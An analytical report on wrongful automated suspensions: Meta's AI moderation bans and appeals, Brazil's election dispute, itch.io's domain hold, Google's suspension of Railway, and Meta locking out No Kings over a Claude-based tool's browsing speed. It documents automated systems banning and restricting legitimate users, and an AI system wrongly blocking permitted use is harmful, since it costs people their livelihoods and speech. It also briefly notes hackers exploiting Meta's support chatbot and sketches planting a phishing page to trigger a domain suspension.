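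If the hackers had posted illegal images, Meta's software may have identified the content correctly but attributed it to the wrong person, much as Google did with Mark Russo's dataset. Blocking the account at once would then have been sensible, since it removes the images and shuts out the hackers. But Meta should have gone on to work out who had been using the account and returned it to Rodney. Meta's March announcement describes an AI system that detected a takeover by a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. If the hackers left similar traces in Rodney's account, a reviewer with access to its history could have found them.

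Hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026, according to Constantin, so Meta has good reason to expect that some of the accounts it bans have been hijacked. If the company doesn't check for a takeover before making a ban permanent, anyone who breaks into an account can get it permanently banned by posting forbidden material.

When Meta restored an account simply because a newspaper asked about it, the evidence was probably not very hard to assess, and the appeal had failed because nobody assessed that evidence properly.

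More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the New York Times story, notes that the group behind the petition also offers an account recovery service, so it has an interest in the matter. The signatures measure discontent, and people can sign without having lost an account.

### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

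Meta defends its newer AI by saying that in the latest tests the systems made, on average, "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations (statement quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times had asked about.

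An improvement on both measures would be real progress, because moving a threshold only improves one at the expense of the other.

The gain may still be modest. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 910 break the rules and 90 do not, which is close to the precision Meta reports for Facebook as a whole. With 10% more violations and 13% fewer mistakes, the AI would remove 1,001 posts correctly and 78 wrongly, raising precision from 91% to about 93%. If "13 percent fewer" instead refers to the share of removals that are wrong, the AI would make 85 mistakes, only 6% fewer than the human reviewers.

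The gain could also disappear if Meta used cheap AI review to check more posts. Reviewing 15% more cases of the same kind would bring the number of mistakes back to its earlier level.

The average could also improve while serious mistakes become more common. If human reviewers wrongly remove 980 posts and wrongly disable 20 accounts over child exploitation, they make 1,000 mistakes. If the AI wrongly removes 810 posts and wrongly disables 60 accounts for the same reason, it makes 870 mistakes, which is 13% fewer, but three times as many people wrongly lose their accounts.

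Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. According to The Decoder, it also trains the models on reviewers' past decisions, so a model can learn the reviewers' misreadings. If the experienced reviewers share a misreading, the comparison won't reveal the error.

To check Meta's claim, an outsider would need the AI's and the human reviewers' verdicts on the same random sample of cases. Other people would have to decide the correct verdicts without seeing either set, and be able to ask users for context. The results should separate account bans from post removals and be broken down by rule and language. Reliably detecting a drop in the error rate from 9% to 7.8% takes roughly 9,000 removals each by the AI and the human reviewers if they handle different cases. Meta removes that many posts in minutes, but it may not have enough cases for a rare offense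 in a less common language. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that Wallace cites, found in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how such systems work or how companies test them.

If Roberts is right about the older tools, the five cases are not evidence that the new models make mistakes. But he was talking only about the bans, and the users mainly complained that the appeals had failed to correct them. The cases also show that the older tools could still shut down a large business in the month Meta announced their successors.

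Some employees, much less satisfied than the company, told The Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and that some moderation teams have lost as much as half their staff. These accounts come from a few insiders, some of whose colleagues had lost their jobs. The claim about languages is compatible with Meta's figure for language coverage, because a model can work in a language and still make more mistakes in it than in English.

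Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. The group can record only the takedowns it learns about, so the rise could be partly due to more people knowing about the group. Some of the takedowns may also have been justified.

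### The Oversight Board's first account case

The most detailed public account of how Meta disables accounts comes from a justified ban. On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanently disabled account, in a case Meta had referred to it. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third called her a whore. The Board agreed that these were credible threats and upheld the ban.

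Meta can permanently ban an account through two largely separate routes. One is the strike system, in which a first strike usually brings only a warning. For most violations, Meta gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. For more severe violations, the limit is four years.

The other route is an immediate ban for a single egregious violation, which the Board calls "one and done". Meta decides these bans case by case, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board found these factors so broad that two reviewers could reach different outcomes from the same information. The threatening account was close to the strike limit but had not crossed it, so Meta used this route to disable it.

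Users would have trouble learning Meta's penalty rules in advance. Meta states on one page that five strikes can lead to a 30-day restriction on creating content, but gives the number as ten on another. The published restrictions apply only to Facebook. Meta told the Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them temporarily from broadcasting live. It had restricted the threatening account this way ten times, with no evident effect on what its owner posted. The Board suggested a read-only period, during which the user could not post.

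Meta did not promptly review either bullseye post. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. In its first internal review, Meta removed the sexual insult but left up the threats, which it identified only in a second review. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. The delay was also unfair to the account's owner, because earlier action might have given him more warnings and a chance to change his behavior.

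Meta therefore missed clear threats around the same time that it took down a children's gym's account. Changing the threshold for enforcement can't fix both mistakes. Meta would need better evidence, such as a reply from the accused user or a report from the person under threat, and a competent reviewer would have to see it in time.

Many of the more than 750 public comments came from users who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. Others said strangers had hacked their accounts before the ban. Because these comments are self-selected, they can't establish an error rate, but they help show where problems occur. The Board thought many of them concerned the "one and done" route. People banned that way don't get a series of warnings first, so the appeal is often their first chance to point out a mistake.

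The Board set out five principles for Meta and other companies:

- Publish clear rules on what leads to a permanent ban, including the number of strikes.
- Give users detailed reasons, and say what part automation and government requests played.
- Share information between companies about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Let users explain their appeal in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
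- Report how many accounts the company disables by each route, broken down by region and language.

The Board warned against running an appealed decision through the same automated process again and expecting a different result. The proposed reports would reveal how many people Meta bans for a single violation, but the Board's list leaves out appeals and reinstatements. Without those figures, nobody could calculate even a minimum number of wrongful bans.

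The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, but it expects to make some in later account cases. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that banned users often can't appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes him and reports that Meta said it would respond in two months.

### Restrictions on Lula's accounts in Brazil

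In October 2026, Meta's errors became an issue in Brazil's presidential election. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on October 25. On October 10, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was limiting his reach and favoring his opponent. The campaign said Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts and removed posts favorable to him from recommendations. It also cited comments about Bolsonaro in which Meta's translation tool had changed "future prisoner" to "future president".

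Most of these were restrictions on reach, which can be harder to detect than a suspension because the account still appears to work. A campaign may see only that fewer people are reading its posts, which could have many other causes. In this case, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta employees had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

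*TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (Richter, 2026) reports that Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to explain itself on the day of the complaint. On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day it did not comply. The court found Meta's first response insufficient, and on October 19 gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate.

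Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. According to Wallace, one of the 17 measures in its filing was that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is much faster than Hanson's week, but the measure did not cover the ordinary accounts on which candidates post. Two hours can also be too long. Meta mistakenly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. With only two candidates left in the race, Meta could have had a person check each restriction before it took effect, except where a post presented an immediate danger.

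Lula's lawyers argued that the errors had all favored one side and that their repetition showed a pattern. Electoral prosecutors also told the court that the errors differed between the candidates, which they said undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

One-sided errors can be weak evidence of favoritism, because a single fault may cause many of them. If ten unrelated errors were each equally likely to hit either campaign, the chance of all ten hitting Lula's would be about 1 in 1,000, but if one fault caused all ten, it would be 1 in 2. A classifier that misreads a phrase popular with one candidate's supporters could produce such a pattern without political intent. To distinguish favoritism from a shared fault, the court would need a log of every restriction on both campaigns, with its cause and duration,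 and the number of posts each campaign published. The candidate is harmed equally in either case, which is a good reason to require equal treatment without waiting for proof of motive.

On November 10, after the runoff, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for giving it incomplete information. Bellizze said that some of what Meta supplied was in a foreign language, in aggregate figures or in generic statements, which made the accusations hard to check (JC, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*). Meta had also missed deadlines (Maia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*). Bellizze declined to find that Meta had shown disrespect for the court (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*).

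The fine is about $1.5 million, or roughly four minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the company might well find it cheaper to pay than to open its systems to inspection. Federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into account takedowns and have since filed a separate civil suit against Meta. The electoral court is still investigating whether Meta favored a candidate and has set no date for a final judgment. Meta calls the accusation false and says outside analyses ignored differences in the campaigns' digital strategies and counted repeated views of the same videos.

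## Whole services taken offline: itch.io's domain and Railway's cloud account

Meta's wrongful bans mostly hurt the people whose accounts it closed. Some accounts support the work of thousands of other people, and suspending one shuts down everything that depends on it. In December 2024, a complaint about a single fan page took the games marketplace itch.io offline for a night. In May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other developers' software, and caused an outage of about eight hours.

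### What a registrar can switch off

A browser finds a website by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of servers. Either the registrar, which sells the name, or the registry, which runs its ending (such as .io), can place a hold that removes the name from that directory. The site's servers keep running and its files remain intact, but browsers can no longer find them. Email to the domain soon fails too, as does every subdomain, such as the separate address a marketplace gives each seller.

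Registrars and registries don't store the website, so they can't delete a page from it. A registrar that receives a complaint about one page can pass it on, reject it, or switch off the whole domain. The hosting company runs the servers, so it can disconnect one of them or give its customer a deadline to remove the page. The people who run the site can delete the page without affecting anything else.

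### How a fan page took down itch.io

The fullest account is a post by itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, on the forum Hacker News, which GamingOnLinux (2024) reprinted. Somebody had made a fan page on itch.io for Funko Fusion, a video game based on the toy company Funko's figurines. The page had screenshots and links to the official site. Funko employs BrandShield, a company that uses AI to search the web for misuse of its clients' brands. BrandShield reported the page separately to itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname. According to Corcoran, the reports alleged "fraud and phishing", which would mean the page was impersonating Funko to steal from visitors.

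Corcoran received the reports five or six days before the outage. He thought they were wrong but removed the page anyway, disabled its creator's account, and told both companies. Linode confirmed this and closed the case. He heard nothing from iwantmyname.

On the evening of Sunday, December 8, an alert told Corcoran that the site was down, and he found that somebody had put the domain on hold. He wrote to the registrar's abuse and support addresses, got no reply, probably because of the hour, and complained on social media. *Itch.io taken down by collectible maker Funko and AI tool Brand Shield* (Kerr, 2024) reports that itch.io published its server's numerical address so that people who knew how to change their computer's settings could still reach the site. It planned to move to a new domain if the outage lasted more than eight hours.

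The domain was working again by 7 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, according to Techdirt's *IP Slapstick*. By then, the marketplace and the developers who sell through it had lost hours of possible sales, as PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* noted. The site hosts more than 200,000 games, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*.

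### Who was to blame

Funko and BrandShield both blamed the registrar. In statements collected in Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024), both said the request concerned one page and denied asking for the whole site to be taken down.

That may be true, but it is a weak defense, because a registrar cannot remove a single page. BrandShield's business is getting online content taken down, so it must have known this. It could have expected iwantmyname to forward the complaint to Corcoran, as it did. But BrandShield had also written to Linode, and that report alone was enough to get the page removed.

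The companies also disagree about what was wrong with the page. Nobody has published BrandShield's report, so the claim that it alleged "fraud and phishing" comes from Corcoran. BrandShield referred in its statement to an "infringement" and an "abuse". Funko said the page was "imitating the Funko Fusion development website", which is at least close to an accusation of phishing. No published account mentions an attempt to collect passwords or payments. Corcoran suspected that BrandShield had chosen the more serious charge because it would get a faster response than an ordinary copyright or trademark complaint. BrandShield would have had a reason to do so, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

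Itch.io blamed "trash" AI software, but people may share the blame. BrandShield's chief executive, Yoav Keren, said that after the software flags something, the company's security staff and lawyers decide what to do. If they did so here, a person looked at the fan page and approved the complaint. According to Slashdot, BrandShield advertises that it detects and removes brand impersonations "with over 98% success". If success means getting a page removed, that rate would count the fan page's removal as a success.

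The registrar's explanation changed a little. On Monday, iwantmyname told the website Polygon that it had reinstated the domain after the owner "finally responded to our notice and took appropriate action", according to PinkNews' *says it was shut down by Funko* (2024). The registrar's owner later told Corcoran that the domain had gone down because Corcoran's earlier reply never arrived. Corcoran says he sent one, and both accounts could be true if the email was lost.

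Even without the reply, the registrar could have opened the reported address and seen that the page was gone. By Corcoran's account, it had been gone for five days when the hold took effect. He also said he had received no final warning. He guesses that nobody closed the ticket, so an automatic system disabled the domain after a set number of days. If so, the system treated silence as evidence of abuse, which is poor evidence because honest owners also miss emails.

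Corcoran saw the status "serverHold", the standard code for a hold by the registry, rather than "clientHold", the code for a hold by the registrar. But the registrar, iwantmyname, probably made the decision, since it tied the suspension to its own unanswered notice. The .io registry may have applied the hold at iwantmyname's request, or the control panel may have shown the wrong label.

### When the complaint is true

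The phishing charge against itch.io was probably false, but suspending a domain can do just as much damage when the complaint is correct. In April 2020, a registrar suspended a domain belonging to the hosting company MIRhosting because of spam. Nesterenko (2020), in *abuse suspension of infrastructure domain names*, told a mailing list on DNS abuse that somebody had hacked a script on one of the company's shared servers and used it to send the spam. The server's name ended in the suspended domain, which MIRhosting had used since 2005 for its infrastructure, including some of its DNS servers. The suspension caused a major outage for customers around the world who had nothing to do with the script.

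This had happened to the company once before, a few years earlier, when the registry Radix suspended another of its domains. Every customer's project had its own subdomain there. Nesterenko accepted that a customer might host phishing tools or viruses on one of these subdomains, but saw no reason to block the rest. Itch.io also gives its creators subdomains, and BrandShield's complaint was about one of them.

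The simple cost rule for thresholds, p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed), doesn't fit such cases, because it assumes that a suspension does harm only when the account is innocent. Let B be the harm to bystanders, who suffer whether or not the complaint is true. Suspending then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong + B, and it is the cheaper choice when

p > (C_wrong + B) / (C_wrong + C_missed)

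If missing the abuse is nine times as bad as wrongly suspending the owner, the threshold for a hold is 10% when there are no bystanders. It rises to 50% if the harm to bystanders is four times that of wrongly suspending the owner, and to 100% if it is nine times. Beyond that, a hold does more harm than good even if the registrar is certain that the abuse is real. A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped MIRhosting's customers, who needed somebody to stop the script and leave the domain alone.

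This also makes an attack easier, because the attacker doesn't have to file a false report. Someone who wanted to shut down a platform could upload a real phishing page to it and then report the page. Nothing suggests that this happened to itch.io, where the fan page seems to have been made by an actual fan. But any site that lets strangers publish is vulnerable to this attack if its registrar responds to one bad page by putting the domain on hold.

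### Blocklists as triggers

Nesterenko didn't say how the registrar had learned of the spam. Registrars often learn of it from blocklists, which are lists of domains or servers that a security group considers dangerous. Other companies use these lists to filter email and web traffic, and some registries also use them to decide which domains to suspend.

Reg Levy, head of compliance at the registrar Tucows, described the result in a reply to Nesterenko (Levy, 2020, *abuse suspension of infrastructure domain names*). Registries were finding a domain on a blocklist and demanding that Tucows take it down, or they would. Some registries would listen if Tucows explained that the domain was infrastructure, or that the customer had been hacked and had fixed the problem. Others told Tucows or the customer to take it up with the blocklist, and would accept no explanation until the domain was removed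 from the list.

A registry that behaves this way acts on the list's verdict without checking it, and imposes a much heavier penalty than the list does. An entry on a blocklist may send a company's email to spam folders, but it leaves the company's website working. The people who run the list may have set their threshold with that smaller penalty in mind. The domain's owner also has to persuade an organization with which they may have no contract, while the registrar, which can see that the problem is over, has no say.

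Openprovider, a registrar that sells domains through resellers, warns in its help page *Abuse investigation by registries* that some registries suspend domains without informing it. The registries usually don't delete these domains, so owners can still renew them and get them working again later.

Radix goes further and suspends some domains before any abuse has occurred. According to Openprovider, Radix looks at signs such as trademarks in the name, the pattern of registrations, the owner's details and similarities to earlier registrations. This could stop a phishing site before it has any victims, and a new domain has few bystanders, so B is close to zero. But Radix then has no abusive page or message to check its prediction against. An owner who thinks the suspension is a mistake has to explain the domain's purpose and ask for its release.

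### ICANN's rules on domain abuse

Changes to registrars' contracts with ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, have given them a firmer duty to act against abuse since April 5, 2024. A registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for DNS abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. Registries have a similar duty.

The term DNS abuse covers phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site) and some spam. Trademark disputes, copyright complaints and general allegations of fraud usually fall outside it, according to guidance from the registrar NiceNIC. A registrar can tell a company with a trademark grievance to contact the site or a court, but it has to take substantiated evidence of phishing seriously, so anyone who wants quick action has an incentive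 to call a trademark problem phishing.

The rules leave the choice of action to the registrar. ICANN's *Advisory* gives only illustrative examples, and following them does not guarantee compliance. TLD Risk's *Domain Abuse* quotes the passage most relevant to cases like MIRhosting's, which calls collateral damage "a particularly important consideration" when someone misuses a legitimate domain without its owner's knowledge. This guidance gives registrars good grounds to avoid a hold when a narrower action would work.

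It also gives them grounds to ignore an unsupported blocklist entry. While the changes were still a proposal, CleanDNS argued that a mere allegation is not actionable evidence, and that a public blocklist entry should trigger no further duty unless evidence reasonably substantiates it. It noted that ICANN's draft treated evidence "readily available" to the company differently. Opening the page in question seems to be the easiest way to get evidence.

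In two years, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations related to DNS abuse, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domain names, according to NiceNIC. ICANN therefore appears to enforce the duty to act, but these figures don't measure how many legitimate domains registrars suspended in the process. Because a registrar under investigation has to produce evidence that it complied, one that is unsure about a complaint may well find it safer to suspend the customer's domain than to explain to ICANN why it did nothing.

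These rules cannot fully explain what happened to itch.io. They apply to generic endings such as .com, but .io is the country code for the British Indian Ocean Territory. A registrar might use the same abuse procedure for every domain it sells, but there is no public evidence on whether iwantmyname did.

ICANN is considering whether registrars that receive evidence against one domain should also check others that seem connected to it. Realtime Register, a registrar in the working group, says the group is discussing what safeguards this would need. Criminals often register many domains at once, so the checks could catch a lot of abuse. But a false report about one of a company's domains would do more harm if it put all of them under suspicion. Checking the other domains carries little risk if the registrar needs separate evidence before suspending them.

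### Google suspends Railway

Railway's outage began with one of its own cloud providers. Railway runs websites, programs and databases for developers, who supply the code. It has more than 3 million users and around 10 million services, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). Some of these services run on Railway's own hardware and others on machines it rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. The Stack (2026) reported that Railway was paying Google about $2 million a month.

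On May 19, 2026, Google mistakenly suspended Railway's main account as part of an automated action against many accounts, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the most detailed description of the outage, written by Railway's own staff. A Railway engineer told Sharwood (2026), in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, that it looked to the company's engineers at first as if everything they had on Google Cloud had been deleted.

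| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring raises an alarm |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but the machines are still off |
| 22:35 | Services outside Google Cloud start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 02:47 | The code-hosting site GitHub starts limiting Railway's requests |
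| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and programming interface work normally |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |

The incident report dates the suspension to 22:20, which can't be right if the engineers had found it a minute earlier. If the suspension began around the first alarm, it lasted about 20 minutes, and the outage lasted roughly 25 times as long.

Google has not explained the suspension publicly, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). The closest thing to an explanation from Google comes from TechRadar, which says it learned that Google had seen a surge in abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that it might lock them out. But Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. Google may have warned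 only some of the accounts, or Railway may have missed a message, but an outsider can't tell without a copy of the warning.

It is also unclear whether anyone mined cryptocurrency on Railway's account. Railway runs code for millions of strangers, so one of its users could have done so on Google's machines, and Google's software would have identified only Railway as the account holder. In that case the software would have correctly detected mining but wrongly treated Railway as the culprit, much as the registrar did with MIRhosting. This is speculation, as is every other explanation until Google gives one. A Railway engineer also suspected that the company had somehow triggered an enforcement rule.

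### Why restoring the account was not enough

Railway ran on Google Cloud, AWS and its own hardware, with redundant connections between all three. Google's suspension still affected more than what ran on Google Cloud, because the system that tracked where each customer's service was running existed only there.

Railway's edge servers, which receive visitors' requests and pass them to the right machine, regularly fetched this information and kept a temporary copy. While the copy lasted, services on AWS and Railway's own hardware worked normally. When it expired, the edge servers could no longer route requests, and visitors got "not found" errors for services that were still running. At the worst point, nobody could reach anything on Railway in any region. Itch.io's outage was similar, in that its servers were working but browsers could not find them.

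Railway had tested this system against the loss of several machines and spread it over several data centers. Those precautions protect against fires, power cuts and broken hardware, but not against the suspension of the Google account that held every copy. The Stack reports that when Railway moved most of its work to its own hardware in 2025, it kept its main database and programming interface on Google Cloud because it considered the risk acceptable. The edge servers could also have kept using the old copy until a new one arrived. Some visitors would have reached the wrong machine or none, but that is better than turning everyone away.

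When Railway got its account back, everything was still offline. Disks, machines and network connections each had to be recovered separately, and the disks were unusable until the network returned. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting to hear whether that delay was Google's fault. Railway then had to restart its own systems in order. It held back new software releases because running the large backlog all at once could have overwhelmed the platform.

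The outage also set off GitHub's automatic defenses. Railway had lost its saved data, so its systems sent GitHub a burst of repeated requests. GitHub limited these requests, which stopped some users from logging in and blocked new releases. The limit was reasonable given the traffic, which Google's mistake had caused.

InfoQ notes that customers could not reach their own database backups while the dashboard and API were down. One business customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. A backup with the same provider helps if a disk fails or someone deletes a file, but not if the provider is unavailable.

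Railway has since decided to use Google Cloud only as a reserve for its core services, spread its database over AWS and its own hardware, and let its edge servers get routing information by other paths. These changes should make a similar suspension much less damaging, but not less likely. Reducing the likelihood is up to Google, which has announced no changes of its own. One sensible change would be to carry out mass suspensions in stages. Software companies often send an update to a small share of machines first, so that a fault shows up before it reaches everyone. Google could similarly have suspended a few of the flagged accounts and checked them before suspending the rest.

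### A smaller customer

Google gave Railway its account back quickly. An engineer complained to Sharwood that Google's support had taken an hour to get involved, but according to the incident report, Railway's account manager at Google was involved within minutes. SSLMate, a much smaller company, had a harder time. Its owner, Andrew Ayer, described three suspensions in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (agwa.name, 2025). SSLMate helps customers manage their websites' security certificates, and uses Google Cloud to connect to customers who also use it.

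In 2024, Google suspended the account without telling Ayer, who found out only after his customers' connections started to fail. Google's support staff told him to write from the email address on the account, but Google had disabled that address and his message bounced. At first they were unwilling to deal with him from another address. They also asked for project numbers that he could look up only by logging in to the suspended account. Google let him back in, restricted him again the next day, and restored full access about 19 hours after that.

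The second suspension, in October 2025, ended almost as soon as Ayer noticed it. The third came a week later. He appealed on a Friday, and on Sunday Google notified him by automated email that it had suspended his access completely. On Monday his blog post reached the front page of Hacker News, and shortly afterwards Google began to restore the account. It never gave him a reason for any of the suspensions.

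The appeal could have succeeded on the same day without the publicity. Corcoran had also turned to social media when he could not reach his registrar, and Google and Meta both restored accounts after a newspaper contacted them. Seeking publicity is of little use to someone without an audience.

Google's security checks also gave Ayer a reason to make his customers less safe. His connection to customers was secure because it needed no permanent keys that a thief could steal, but it depended on SSLMate having a Google account. The easiest way to avoid that dependence would be to have every customer hand over a permanent key. His other option was to replace one simple step for each customer with seven complicated ones.

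### Checking what depends on an account

The itch.io and Railway suspensions needed different checks. An outsider's complaint led to the itch.io suspension, and iwantmyname should have verified that complaint by looking at one page. Google suspended Railway based on its own data, which nobody outside Google could have corrected in time because nobody outside knew the suspension was coming.

Both providers could easily have found out how many people a suspension would affect. Google was billing Railway about $2 million a month and had assigned it an account manager. iwantmyname could have seen from itch.io's home page that the site was a marketplace full of other people's games. Either company could have required a person to reach such a customer by phone and approve the suspension before it took effect. In 2020, Nesterenko made a similar suggestion, that infrastructure domains be protected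 from immediate suspension over low-priority abuse.

The obvious objection is that criminals would move to the protected services. They already favor popular platforms for phishing pages, partly because blocking a whole platform disrupts so many legitimate users, and a formal exemption would make that safer for them. Large customers would also get better treatment than small ones, who are less able to survive an outage.

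Both problems are manageable if the protection is a short delay and depends on who would lose service, not on how much the customer pays. MIRhosting's domain probably earned its registrar little, yet customers around the world relied on it. A platform could keep its protection only as long as it removed reported pages quickly, as itch.io did. If a page was actively stealing passwords and the platform didn't answer, the registrar could still ask the host to disconnect the page's server before acting against the domain.

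## Suspensions involving AI agents and AI accounts in 2026

Google never said publicly what its software had detected on Railway's account. Five months later, Meta suspended a protest group's Instagram account and said an AI agent had been reading Instagram too fast. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using accounts, tools and credentials. It needs access to the services it works on and an account with the company that supplies its AI model, and either a service or the model supplier can cut it off.

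### No Kings goes offline

No Kings, a coalition that organizes protests against President Donald Trump, held a national day of action on Saturday, October 17, 2026. By its own count, millions of people attended nearly 3,000 events meant to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta hid the coalition's Instagram page and locked out the people who ran it.

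The No Kings Coalition (2026) set out the timeline in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days later. Its staff heard nothing from Meta for about 90 minutes. At 3:03 p.m. the page became visible again, and Meta admitted by email that it had taken the account offline by mistake. The administrators could not get back in until 5:41 p.m., or 5:33 according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). Either way, more than 60% of the lockout came after Meta had admitted the mistake.

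Just after 6 p.m., Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that accounts can trigger automated systems when they "post, share or comment at very high frequencies", and that No Kings had done so. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

Stone gave a different explanation on Sunday. Instagram's engineers had found that the main trigger was reading activity. A tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been going through profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate, which Stone said had looked like a bot rather than a person browsing.

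The new explanation fits the coalition's objection, since an account can read a lot without posting anything. It is also much harder to check, because only Meta can see how much an account has read, whereas anyone could count the posts on a public page.

### Why an honest agent looks like a bot

Services look for bots because high-speed automated activity has often meant abuse, such as copying personal data in bulk or running thousands of fake accounts. Speed is a good sign of automation because a person can't open hundreds of pages in quick succession, but it is a good sign of abuse only as long as honest people browse manually. An organizer who asks an agent to find posts about 3,000 local events could easily produce the same traffic as a data thief. Meta's software may have correctly identified the traffic as automated and erred only in treating it as abuse.

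Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its speed rule flags 900 of the abusive accounts and 10 honest ones, so its precision is 99%. Then 2% of the honest users start working through agents, and a tenth of those agents are fast enough to trigger the rule. The service now flags about 2,000 more honest accounts, and its precision falls to 31%, although neither the rule nor the amount of abuse has changed.

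Raising the speed limit would help only a little. A data thief can stay below the limit by spreading the work over many accounts. Honest users have no reason to disguise their agents now, but they will have one if services start suspending people for using recognizable agents.

It would be better to ask who is operating the software and what it is doing. Stone said Meta's systems had detected a Claude tool, so Meta could apparently identify the product, at least in hindsight. He also said the reading rate had "sharply increased" that day, which suggests the tool had already been in use and Meta had tolerated it.

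A fourfold increase is weak evidence of abuse on the busiest day of a campaign, when the organizers' activity would have been far above normal anyway. Meta hasn't said what the normal rate was. If it was 10 pages a minute, the tool read 40, which is fast for a person but slow for a program designed to copy Instagram.

Meta's response was also much broader than the problem required. If Meta was worried about the tool's reading, it could have slowed the tool down, as GitHub did with Railway's burst of requests, and left the page alone. A sudden change in behavior can also mean that somebody has stolen an account, and a thief could have used this one to send protesters to the wrong place or post false voting information. Meta could have prevented that by blocking new posts until an administrator confirmed their identity, while still letting followers read the old ones.

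On October 26, fourteen attorneys general wrote to Meta about the suspension. Nguyen (2026), in *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity*, reports that Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the company owed the public a clear explanation. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Urges Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* recounts that the group concluded Meta seemed unable to tell legitimate political activity from bots, and asked how it would do so in future. But the two can overlap, since an agent working for a protest group is a bot engaged in legitimate political activity. Meta would do better to check whether the account's owner authorized the software and whether the software is causing harm.

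### What the automated review corrected

Meta says an automated review found the mistake about an hour after the suspension and restored the account. The coalition says Meta acted only after an intense public backlash. Both could be true if an employee noticed the complaints and started the review, but Meta hasn't said what prompted the review or what evidence it used that the original system lacked. By the coalition's times, the page returned 93 minutes after the suspension, so the review may have finished well before then.

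The review made the page visible again, but its administrators could not get in for another two and a half hours. During that time, organizers could not use the page to announce a change of plan. Railway had a similar problem when Google restored its account but its machines stayed off.

On the day of the suspension, the coalition demanded that Meta make sure this never happened again "to any account" (DeFrank, 2026, *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*). In a later letter, it asked for a person to review, within an hour, every automated moderation decision related to the midterms. That would have done little to shorten this outage, because the automated review also took about an hour. A check before the suspension could have prevented the outage.

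Meta already has a program, called cross-check, that lets it designate important civic groups so that a person reviews a decision against them before it takes effect. In a statement on October 20, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it was unclear why No Kings was not in the program. Membership might not have prevented the suspension, because a network security system triggered it and Meta designed cross-check mainly for decisions about content.

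### What Meta has not disclosed

According to Business Standard, Stone's revised statement did not specify which Claude tool had read the pages, who had operated it or what it had been doing for the account. In a letter dated the next day, the coalition neither confirms nor denies using Claude. It asks Meta which actions broke which rule and whether the company will release its enforcement logs. Without an answer, it is unclear whether Meta considers the reading itself acceptable or only thinks the penalty was wrong.

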